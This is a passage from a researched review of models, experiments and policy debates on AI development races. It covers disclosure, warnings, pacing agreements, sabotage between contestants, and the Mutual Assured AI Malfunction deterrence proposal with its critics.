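A warning about danger has a different effect from news about who is ahead, as the same formulas can show. Suppose a warning persuades every team that the drop from a safe win to a disaster is twice as large as they had thought, while the drop from winning to losing is unchanged. On the model's scale, where a disaster is 0 and a safe win is 1, the drop from winning to losing is now half as large as before, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and public information, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23%. As in the simple games, a warning doesn't change the risk if it also makes losing look worse in the same proportion.

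One weakness of the model is that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A lab might become more careful if it discovered it was close to building something dangerous, so the finding that a team is better off not knowing its own capability is less convincing than the finding about close rivals.

### Races that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins even if the lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the model for two states but lets luck affect who wins. A state whose score is L higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6 and to 99% when m is 50.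 The original model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are generally more dangerous, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether disclosure helps. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. When luck matters more, two close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability is slower to change. It can't tell whether it is hopelessly behind or facing an equally weak rival, so it keeps taking risks. Having no information was never more dangerous than having private information, however much luck mattered.

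Disclosure therefore makes a race safer when a laggard learns that it has little chance of winning, and more dangerous when two rivals learn that they are nearly level in a race that a small lead will decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Soviet missiles and satellites. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. American officials could not see the true numbers and believed they were behind, so they built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet lead was narrow, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

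The missile case supports the model less than it first appears to. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Reliable information might have prevented the alarm of 1957, but it didn't stop the build-up once that had begun. Both cases also provide more evidence about speed and numbers than about how much safety each side gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when people clearly understand how effort leads to success, as when a new technology is a version of an existing one. An AI race would be decisive if companies could win by building larger versions of today's systems, but not if winning depended on an unknown scientific idea. A confident warning that superintelligence will soon arrive by a known route could therefore make states less careful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about unfounded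 hype.

A warning about the size of the disaster works better. In all three information cases, a higher average harm from disaster makes the race safer or leaves it equally safe. But a state that fears disaster will still choose less safety against a careless rival than against one that shares its fear. It will also be less careful if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, since its own precautions then protect it less. If enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses 55% as much safety when both sides' safety counts equally as when only the winner's counts, unless the maximum of 1 applies.

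### Watching a rival stop

Both of these models leave out the main use of information in an arms agreement, which is to let each side respond to what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. The risk of disaster comes from the more advanced firm's development, and it rises or stays the same as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone, and each keeps earning from what it has already built.

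Suppose that another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival had stopped developing. The firm would then want to stop too once the chance of disaster in that month reached 2%. If the rival is still racing, stopping means falling behind without ending the danger. But if the rival can see the firm stop, it will be the only one still developing, facing a 2% risk for a 2% gain, and will stop too. Each firm can foresee this, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by the time the monthly risk reaches 2%. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

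Fudenberg and Koh point out that observing a rival's moves isn't an issue in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because each team moves only once. A team that learns its rival's capability in that model learns only whether cutting corners is worthwhile, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can see that its rival has stopped and stop in return. This difference is the main reason the models lead to opposite conclusions about openness. The newer model also has no finish line. If one firm could build a decisive AI before its rival had time to react, seeing the rival's moves would be much less useful.

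Openness can do harm even when firms can respond, because each would rather stop second. If news travels quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can therefore make both firms wait, removing an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster news restores it. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) drew the lesson that a slowdown needs both openness and trust. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

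Trust here means a firm's belief that its rival is rational enough to stop if it sees the firm stop. When trust is too low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. A warning about AI can give firms reason to stop sooner by persuading them that the danger is greater, but it can also persuade them that their rival is reckless and will never stop, which can leave racing until disaster strikes as the only equilibrium. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed such distrust in September 2026, when he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

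Gan considered a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would have set. This result depends on sharing the findings themselves, because a lab that announced only how capable its AI was would keep its lead.

### When a warning comes from a rival

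Evidence of danger can be as hard to share as news of progress, because the people who see it first may be competitors in the race. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the leading machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting an approaching danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

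A lab has reason to doubt a rival's warning, because the rival gains ground if the lab slows down and so has an incentive to exaggerate. A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous, and that its rival's tests raise an alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If the lab is sure that the rival reports honestly, an alarm raises its estimate to 50%. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival would have sounded the alarm whatever the tests showed, its estimate rises only to 16%.

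The paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a danger look worse. Once rivals suspect that a lab publishes its most frightening results and withholds reassuring ones, they have reason to discount even accurate results.

On this model, a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, because an exaggeration would soon be exposed and the sender would gain little from it. In the calculation above, if the chance of such a false alarm falls from 50% to 5%, an alarm raises the estimate to 41%. A lab with a long lead may be the first to see a new danger, but its warning is less credible, because its rivals can't run the same tests on AI they haven't built yet and have the most reason to suspect it of wanting to keep them behind.

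Two rival labs may fail to act together even when both believe a warning. The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set their risk threshold for acting too high, with the result that compelling warnings bring no joint action. (Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in a state after its cause has gone.) Suppose each lab would start a safety project alone only if it put the chance of disaster above 80%, but would join its rival's project at 30%. If the evidence convinces both labs that the chance is 60%, neither will start a project, although each would join one if the other started it.

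Suspicion of this kind is already part of the public argument. Fudenberg and Koh noted that after the heads of several American AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. They cited the writer Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI. Axios pointed out that the labs had spent years warning of the danger while their business grew. That month, OpenAI raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps to build its successors. Two days later, it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A rival could believe the warning was sincere and still conclude from the second announcement that it needed to hurry.

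A public warning from people outside the race avoids part of this problem, because they don't gain a lead when a lab slows down and both labs hear them at the same time. Critics can still question their motives or competence, and the warning doesn't by itself lower the level of risk at which each lab would act alone. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses a system of reciprocal warnings backed by tamper-evident records, but concedes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

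A limited disaster that everyone could see might be the most credible warning. Many people expect such a "warning shot" to bring rivals together. Tan predicts that it would change little unless it also changed what the rivals stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause. It could even speed up a race in which each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. The same disaster could make both sides stop sooner if each could see the other stop and had time to respond, but Tan's model excludes that case.

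## Do people in competitions cut corners or sabotage rivals when the stakes rise?

Models of AI races assume that companies and governments work out their best move and make it. Real people may be more frightened, trusting or spiteful than the models assume. Nobody can run an experiment on a real race to superintelligence, but economists have paid volunteers to compete for small prizes, and policy researchers have asked officials and technologists to act out AI crises.

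### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and had each run an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, knowing the other's previous choice. The safe choice moved a player forward one step and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately (2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe). The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

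Unsafe choices brought a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a player who chose unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

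In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would get 59 units each. If one of them always chose unsafe instead, that player could expect 109 units with a maximum of 10%, 49 with 60% and 12 with 90%. The two higher maximums should therefore have deterred players from always choosing unsafe against a rival who always chose safe. But if the rival always chose unsafe, a player earned more by always choosing unsafe than by always choosing safe, whatever the maximum. For players limited to these two strategies, the higher maximums created a trust game.

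But a player could also beat a rival who always chose safe by making a single unsafe choice, which carried only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum chance was 90%. A player who did this could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 from staying safe throughout.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and included 338 in the main analysis. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose safe more often with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and they expected people who liked taking risks, as measured by their choice among several gambles, to make more unsafe choices.

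Both predictions failed. Players chose unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their taste for gambling didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model had predicted. Players in that group chose unsafe more often in a simple comparison, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in regressions that allowed for paired players influencing each other. The experiment offers only weak evidence that a greater risk made people more careful.

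Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to match their rival's last choice. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Recklessness may have spread from one player to the other, or some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. The type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. In that analysis, the estimated effect was less than half as large for players whose own last choice was safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

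The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe next, but this result is significant only if the regression includes the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.048 with it and 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, those who were further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe again. The data fit the claim that falling behind makes people reckless in some situations, but they don't show that it does so in general.

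The players were also not AI developers. A setback hurt only the reckless player, and someone who lost the race was safe, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a danger they share. It also can't show whether competition or a bigger prize makes people more reckless, because every player had a rival and the prize was always 100 units.

Earlier experiments did vary the prizes. Reviewing them, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in contests often take greater risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, or when they have little chance of winning. The second finding supports Roussel and colleagues' prediction, based on their model, that a state well behind in a race will take risks with safety.

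### Acting out an AI crisis

War games involve people whose jobs are closer to the real decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND. The participants meet under a mock national security adviser and first learn that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI. They have to decide what to recommend to the president.

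Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those who stressed the safety risks leaned towards an understanding with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantage. Participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise US-China relations.

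This is close to the distinction between awareness of power and awareness of danger, and it suggests that the two beliefs lead to opposite policy advice. But the participants already had opinions when they arrived. Someone who already wanted to confront China might play down the danger from AI because it was an argument for compromise. To find out whether a warning changes people's advice, the organisers would need to give it to some randomly chosen groups and not to others.

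The RAND exercise also starts with China's crash programme already under way, so participants never find out whether China would have held back if the United States had. Other designers build AI race games partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so those games are a poor test of what people would conclude without such prompting.

Girven says the goal of RAND's wider series of AGI exercises is to prepare for decisions rather than to predict them. RAND has run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. That is enough to find arguments and options that planners have overlooked, but not to estimate how often a real government would choose to race, especially since the players couldn't lose an election or start a war.

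### Why contests encourage sabotage

A competitor can also get ahead by damaging a rival. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied this in companies that reward workers for doing better than their colleagues. He argued that such companies should keep pay differences fairly small, because larger ones make workers less cooperative.

The reasoning is simple. Let G be the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. A contestant can spend resources on effort, e, which improves its own performance, or on sabotage, s, which worsens a rival's. A contestant who wants the highest expected payoff will increase each activity until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

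G × (increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of e) = cost of one more unit of e

G × (increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of s) = cost of one more unit of s

These are the first-order conditions for the best choice. G appears in both, so a wider gap encourages both useful work and sabotage. Raising both prizes by the same amount leaves G unchanged, so it encourages neither.

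Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this with three contestants, one of whom could win the larger prize. Each contestant's output was its own effort, minus the sabotage by the other two, plus a random number between −60 and 60. Effort cost e²/70 and sabotage cost s²/20. If all three behave alike, one more unit of either activity raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/120. The conditions become

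G/120 = 2e/70, so e = 7G/24

G/120 = 2s/20, so s = G/12.

If the winner gets 164 and each loser gets 68, the gap is 96, so one more unit of effort or sabotage is worth 96/120 = 0.8. Contestants should then choose 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. Sabotage by the other two reduces each contestant's output by 16 units, which cancels more than half of their effort.

| Gap between prizes | Effort | Sabotage | Expected output |
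|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 96 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 192 | 56 | 16 | 24 |

In an AI race, the gap between the prizes corresponds to the winner's advantage. A warning gives companies more reason to hurry and to damage each other if it convinces them that the first to build superintelligence will take everything, but not if it convinces them only that AI will be very valuable to everyone, including the runner-up.

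We can extend this model to include fear of a catastrophe. Suppose each unit of effort raises the danger enough to lower the contestant's payoff by 0.4, and each unit of sabotage raises its payoff by 0.4 by holding back dangerous rivals. If the gap is 96, another unit of effort is now worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and effort falls from 28 to 14. Another unit of sabotage is worth 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and sabotage rises from 8 to 12. A frightened company would therefore slow its own work but do more to damage its rivals. This result depends on sabotage making the race safer. If damaged rivals abandoned their safety work to catch up, fear would discourage sabotage.

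### What contestants do to each other

Harbring and Irlenbusch ran their contest with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, who played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One player in each group acted as an employer, who set the prizes and earned more when the other three produced more. Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap between the prizes, but less than the theory predicted. For every 100 units added to the gap, effort rose by 11 instead of 29, and sabotage by about 4 instead of 8.

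When the employer offered equal pay, nobody could gain by harming others, but average sabotage in the basic version of the game was still 5.7, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize to win. Evidently, some people harm others without any material reason. A higher total wage made the students work harder, perhaps out of gratitude, but it didn't make them sabotage each other less.

The basic instructions avoided loaded words and had players choose two numbers, A and B. In another version, the instructions described the players as an employer and employees and called the second number "sabotage". The average level of sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, but the word itself may explain only part of the drop because the new wording changed the whole setting.

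Letting all four players message each other had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4, and effort rose from 34 to 44. Employers who could talk with the contestants offered equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the basic game, so the groups were partly agreeing to remove the contest. The direct effect of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the final round, when players had no future cooperation to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreement also relies on the players having future cooperation to protect. AI companies can talk to each other too, but they have no employer who can agree to make the prizes equal.

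*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a review of the research, found that the strongest contestants attract the most sabotage. With three or more contestants, everyone else has to beat the leader. Experiments by Oliver Gürtler and colleagues confirmed that players who were ahead before the final round suffered more sabotage, and that the prospect of sabotage made people work less hard earlier on. A leading AI company that expected sabotage might therefore slow down. It might instead hide how far ahead it was, which can keep weak rivals taking risks in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

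Making a contest more equal can also lead to more foul play. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury studied British horse races in which the better horses had to carry extra weight. The weights made the favourites less likely to win, but jockeys were also more likely to bump or obstruct each other. In an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues, people sabotaged each other to rank higher even though they all received a fixed wage. If the same is true of AI companies, frequently publishing rankings of their models could provoke some hostility even without a larger prize.

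Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do, so researchers have turned to sport, where referees record fouls. After Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. They interpret the extra attackers as effort and the extra defenders and fouls as sabotage. This interpretation fits the theory, although stopping a goal within the rules is a doubtful example of sabotage.

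### Sabotage, theft and copying between companies

Companies sabotaged each other long before AI. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how, in the 1890s, the head of the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow competitors from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. Employees sabotage each other too. An engineer at Microsoft, which used to rank employees against each other, reported that colleagues openly undermined one another's work, often by withholding information.

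These cases differ from espionage, in which a company copies a rival's work and leaves the original intact. They also differ from ordinary competition, such as cutting prices or hiring a rival's engineers, which may hurt the rival but is mainly meant to improve the company's own position. The difference between sabotage and espionage matters for safety because successfully sabotaging a laggard widens the leader's lead, while stealing from the leader narrows it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead makes teams reckless when they can see each other's capabilities.

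The clearest public case of alleged sabotage at an AI developer involved one of the company's own interns. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Chinese press reports attributed the interference to resentment over how the team divided its resources, which resembles the rivalry at Microsoft more than a conflict over humanity's future.

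Theft and alleged copying are better known than sabotage. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Prosecutors said the engineer had been secretly working with Chinese technology companies and planned to profit from the stolen files. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique called distillation. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in February 2026. Distillation can help a company catch up cheaply, but it doesn't damage the copied model.

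The apparent motives in these cases were a workplace grievance, money and the wish to catch up with a rival, rather than fear of catastrophe. The economics of contests can explain all three without reference to AI risk. Companies also have strong reasons not to attack each other openly, since they can be sued and lose customers, and their staff can go to prison. Governments face weaker constraints, and some strategists have proposed that they openly threaten sabotage.

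## Would states that fear superintelligence sabotage each other's projects?

A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence might try to stop its rival from building it first. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the state thinks is imminent.) Since 2024, several writers have argued that advanced AI gives states an unusually strong reason for preventive attacks. Some of them hope that the threat of attack could prevent a race.

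### Why a state might attack early

Fighting is wasteful, so two rational states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained how shifts in power can prevent such a deal. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, which is known as the commitment problem.

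Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a fight today but only a 5% chance once its rival has superintelligence, and each side would lose the equivalent of a fifth of what is at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the stake. Fighting later is worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the state would rather give in, and the rival could take everything. Both would gain from a lasting deal that gave each of them at least 0.3. But the rival would have no reason to keep the deal once it was stronger, so the state does better by attacking now.

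The rival could try to prevent an attack by making concessions now, but the most it can offer is all the benefits that arise before the shift. That is enough only if those benefits make up at least 30% of the total, which is unlikely if superintelligence is months away. If the state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 40%, the threshold would be 12.5%, because the state could still demand a fifth of the later benefits. A warning that superintelligence is both near and decisive therefore strengthens the case for an early attack, because the rival has less to offer before the shift and the state can expect less after it.

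Fear of being attacked can also lead to war, even if neither side wants one. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose each side would lose 2 by striking first and 5 if its rival struck first, but nothing if both waited. A side will strike if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival is about to, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to strike too. With AI projects, the danger depends on what a first strike would achieve. Striking first would offer little protection if it destroyed data centres but left the victim's missiles and hackers untouched, and much more if it disabled AI that the victim's defences ran on.

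Sabotage is cheaper than war but may fail, or may lead to war anyway. Suppose a state will lose everything if it waits and will keep half the stake if sabotage works. Sabotage then pays if

0.5 × (chance that it works) > (chance of escalation) × (cost of escalation).

The table shows the highest risk of escalation that the state would accept.

| Chance that sabotage works | Escalation costs twice the stake | Escalation costs ten times the stake |
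|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% |

These figures are for a state that fears only its rival's power. If it also thinks the rival has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and that the resulting loss would be ten times the stake, the value of waiting falls from 0 to −1.5. Successful sabotage then improves the state's position by 2 instead of 0.5, so every figure in the table is four times as high. With an 80% chance of success, the state would accept a 16% risk of the more damaging escalation, rather than 4%. Fear of disaster therefore encourages sabotage here, as it did in the model of contests.

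### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed building a deterrence regime on this willingness to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. The argument has five steps.

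1. Each state believes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
2. No state will rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
3. States can find out about a rival's project and disrupt it. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.
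4. The rival can't protect its project in time. Data centres above ground are vulnerable to missiles. Putting them underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
5. A state that is considering a bid for dominance foresees all this and doesn't make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that states will have to work to keep it stable. They want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Threats of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They intend the standoff to give states time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

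*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because states want the capabilities it would forbid and would suspect each other of continuing in secret. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to work despite this mistrust, because a state doesn't need to trust a rival whose project it can disable.

### The objections and the reply

Critics from RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute soon responded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

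One objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival destroys, so it has little reason not to race. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a project costs 5% of what winning is worth, and sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. If sabotage also brought further losses equal to half the value of winning, the threshold would be about 63%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a determined racer, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

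A state must also know when to attack. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three RAND critics doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American success could take China by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would improve visibility. But a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its work, so the threat could reduce visibility before any inspections begin.

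It's also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. Delaney objects that a state could approach this point through small increases in computing power, none of which would seem to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion might be over within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

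Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, the feedback loop of AI improving AI takes months or years. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying the threshold, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. The comparison is imperfect because a country would notice if its power grid went down, but might not notice human researchers gradually disappearing from a foreign laboratory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, and that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible.

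Peter Wildeford and Delaney also objected that victims often can't tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because MAIM works by stopping projects and doesn't depend on retaliation. That may be true for the saboteur, but attribution matters to a victim that wants to deter attacks, because threats of punishment work poorly against an attacker who can stay hidden. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Mueller discusses how a state could deter attacks on its AI. Secrecy also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, in the same reply, that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, because a rival that mistakes sabotage for an engineering failure will learn nothing from it.

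Even a successful attack might not delay the rival for long. Abecassis argues that sabotage wouldn't harm a determined rival enough to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that few cyberattacks have had a large impact, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. In the example above, if a delay brought only a quarter of the benefit of stopping the project for good, the acceptable risk of the more harmful escalation would fall from 4% to 1%. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, argue that a powerful state could hold a rival back for months or even years by cutting off its access to advanced AI hardware, which depends on fragile supply chains.

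Dispersed computing makes sabotage harder. The RAND critic says in a later essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think sabotage could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja think slowing it is enough, because MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They also say that frontier projects still need data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to bury.

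The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate to missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI companies became good at stopping hackers and spies, states could sabotage a rival's project only with missiles, and a state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous AI there. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that an agreed series of escalating responses would reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and say they can't determine which risk is greater. MAIM could be safer than an unrestrained race and still be more dangerous than an agreement that states reached without such threats.

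Delaney estimated the probability of MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is far from Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM is the default. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is more likely than not.

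In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM's deliberate vulnerability. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. Resilience would make sabotage less tempting, but it would also remove the threat of sabotage that is supposed to slow everyone down under MAIM.

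### If superintelligence would be decisive

The belief that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others gives states a reason both to race and to sabotage their rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and China and Russia understand this, they have reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.

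They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to hurry. It might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety.

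Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. That threshold is low, but it depends on the payoffs chosen. In a less hopeful example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it instead. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race.

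This argument against people who favour racing relies on their own assumptions without showing that those assumptions are true. If they expect superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage, they can't consistently expect a rival to do nothing to stop them. The argument doesn't show that war is likely, because the advantage may not be decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, and argue that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many levels, say level 30 against level 15. The usual argument for racing assumes that, at some point, a lead of one level is enough. A lead of many levels would be hard to build while rivals can steal models, copy them cheaply or sabotage the leader. A sudden acceleration of AI research might create one, but it would also make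 the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no state would have the advantage.

They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing, so their conclusion also depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation. If those benefits raised the payoff for joint restraint to 4, a state would do better by holding back once it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

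Fearon's work on the commitment problem helps to explain preventive attacks, but he thinks AI gives states little reason to launch them. In his essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that even a state with superintelligence couldn't reliably escape nuclear retaliation. Its rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, randomise its plans or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities, and nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under realistic conditions. He cites North Korea, whose small nuclear force makes it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. In the earlier calculation, the declining state could expect 30% of the stake from fighting now, so it would prefer to wait if nuclear weapons guaranteed it 40%.

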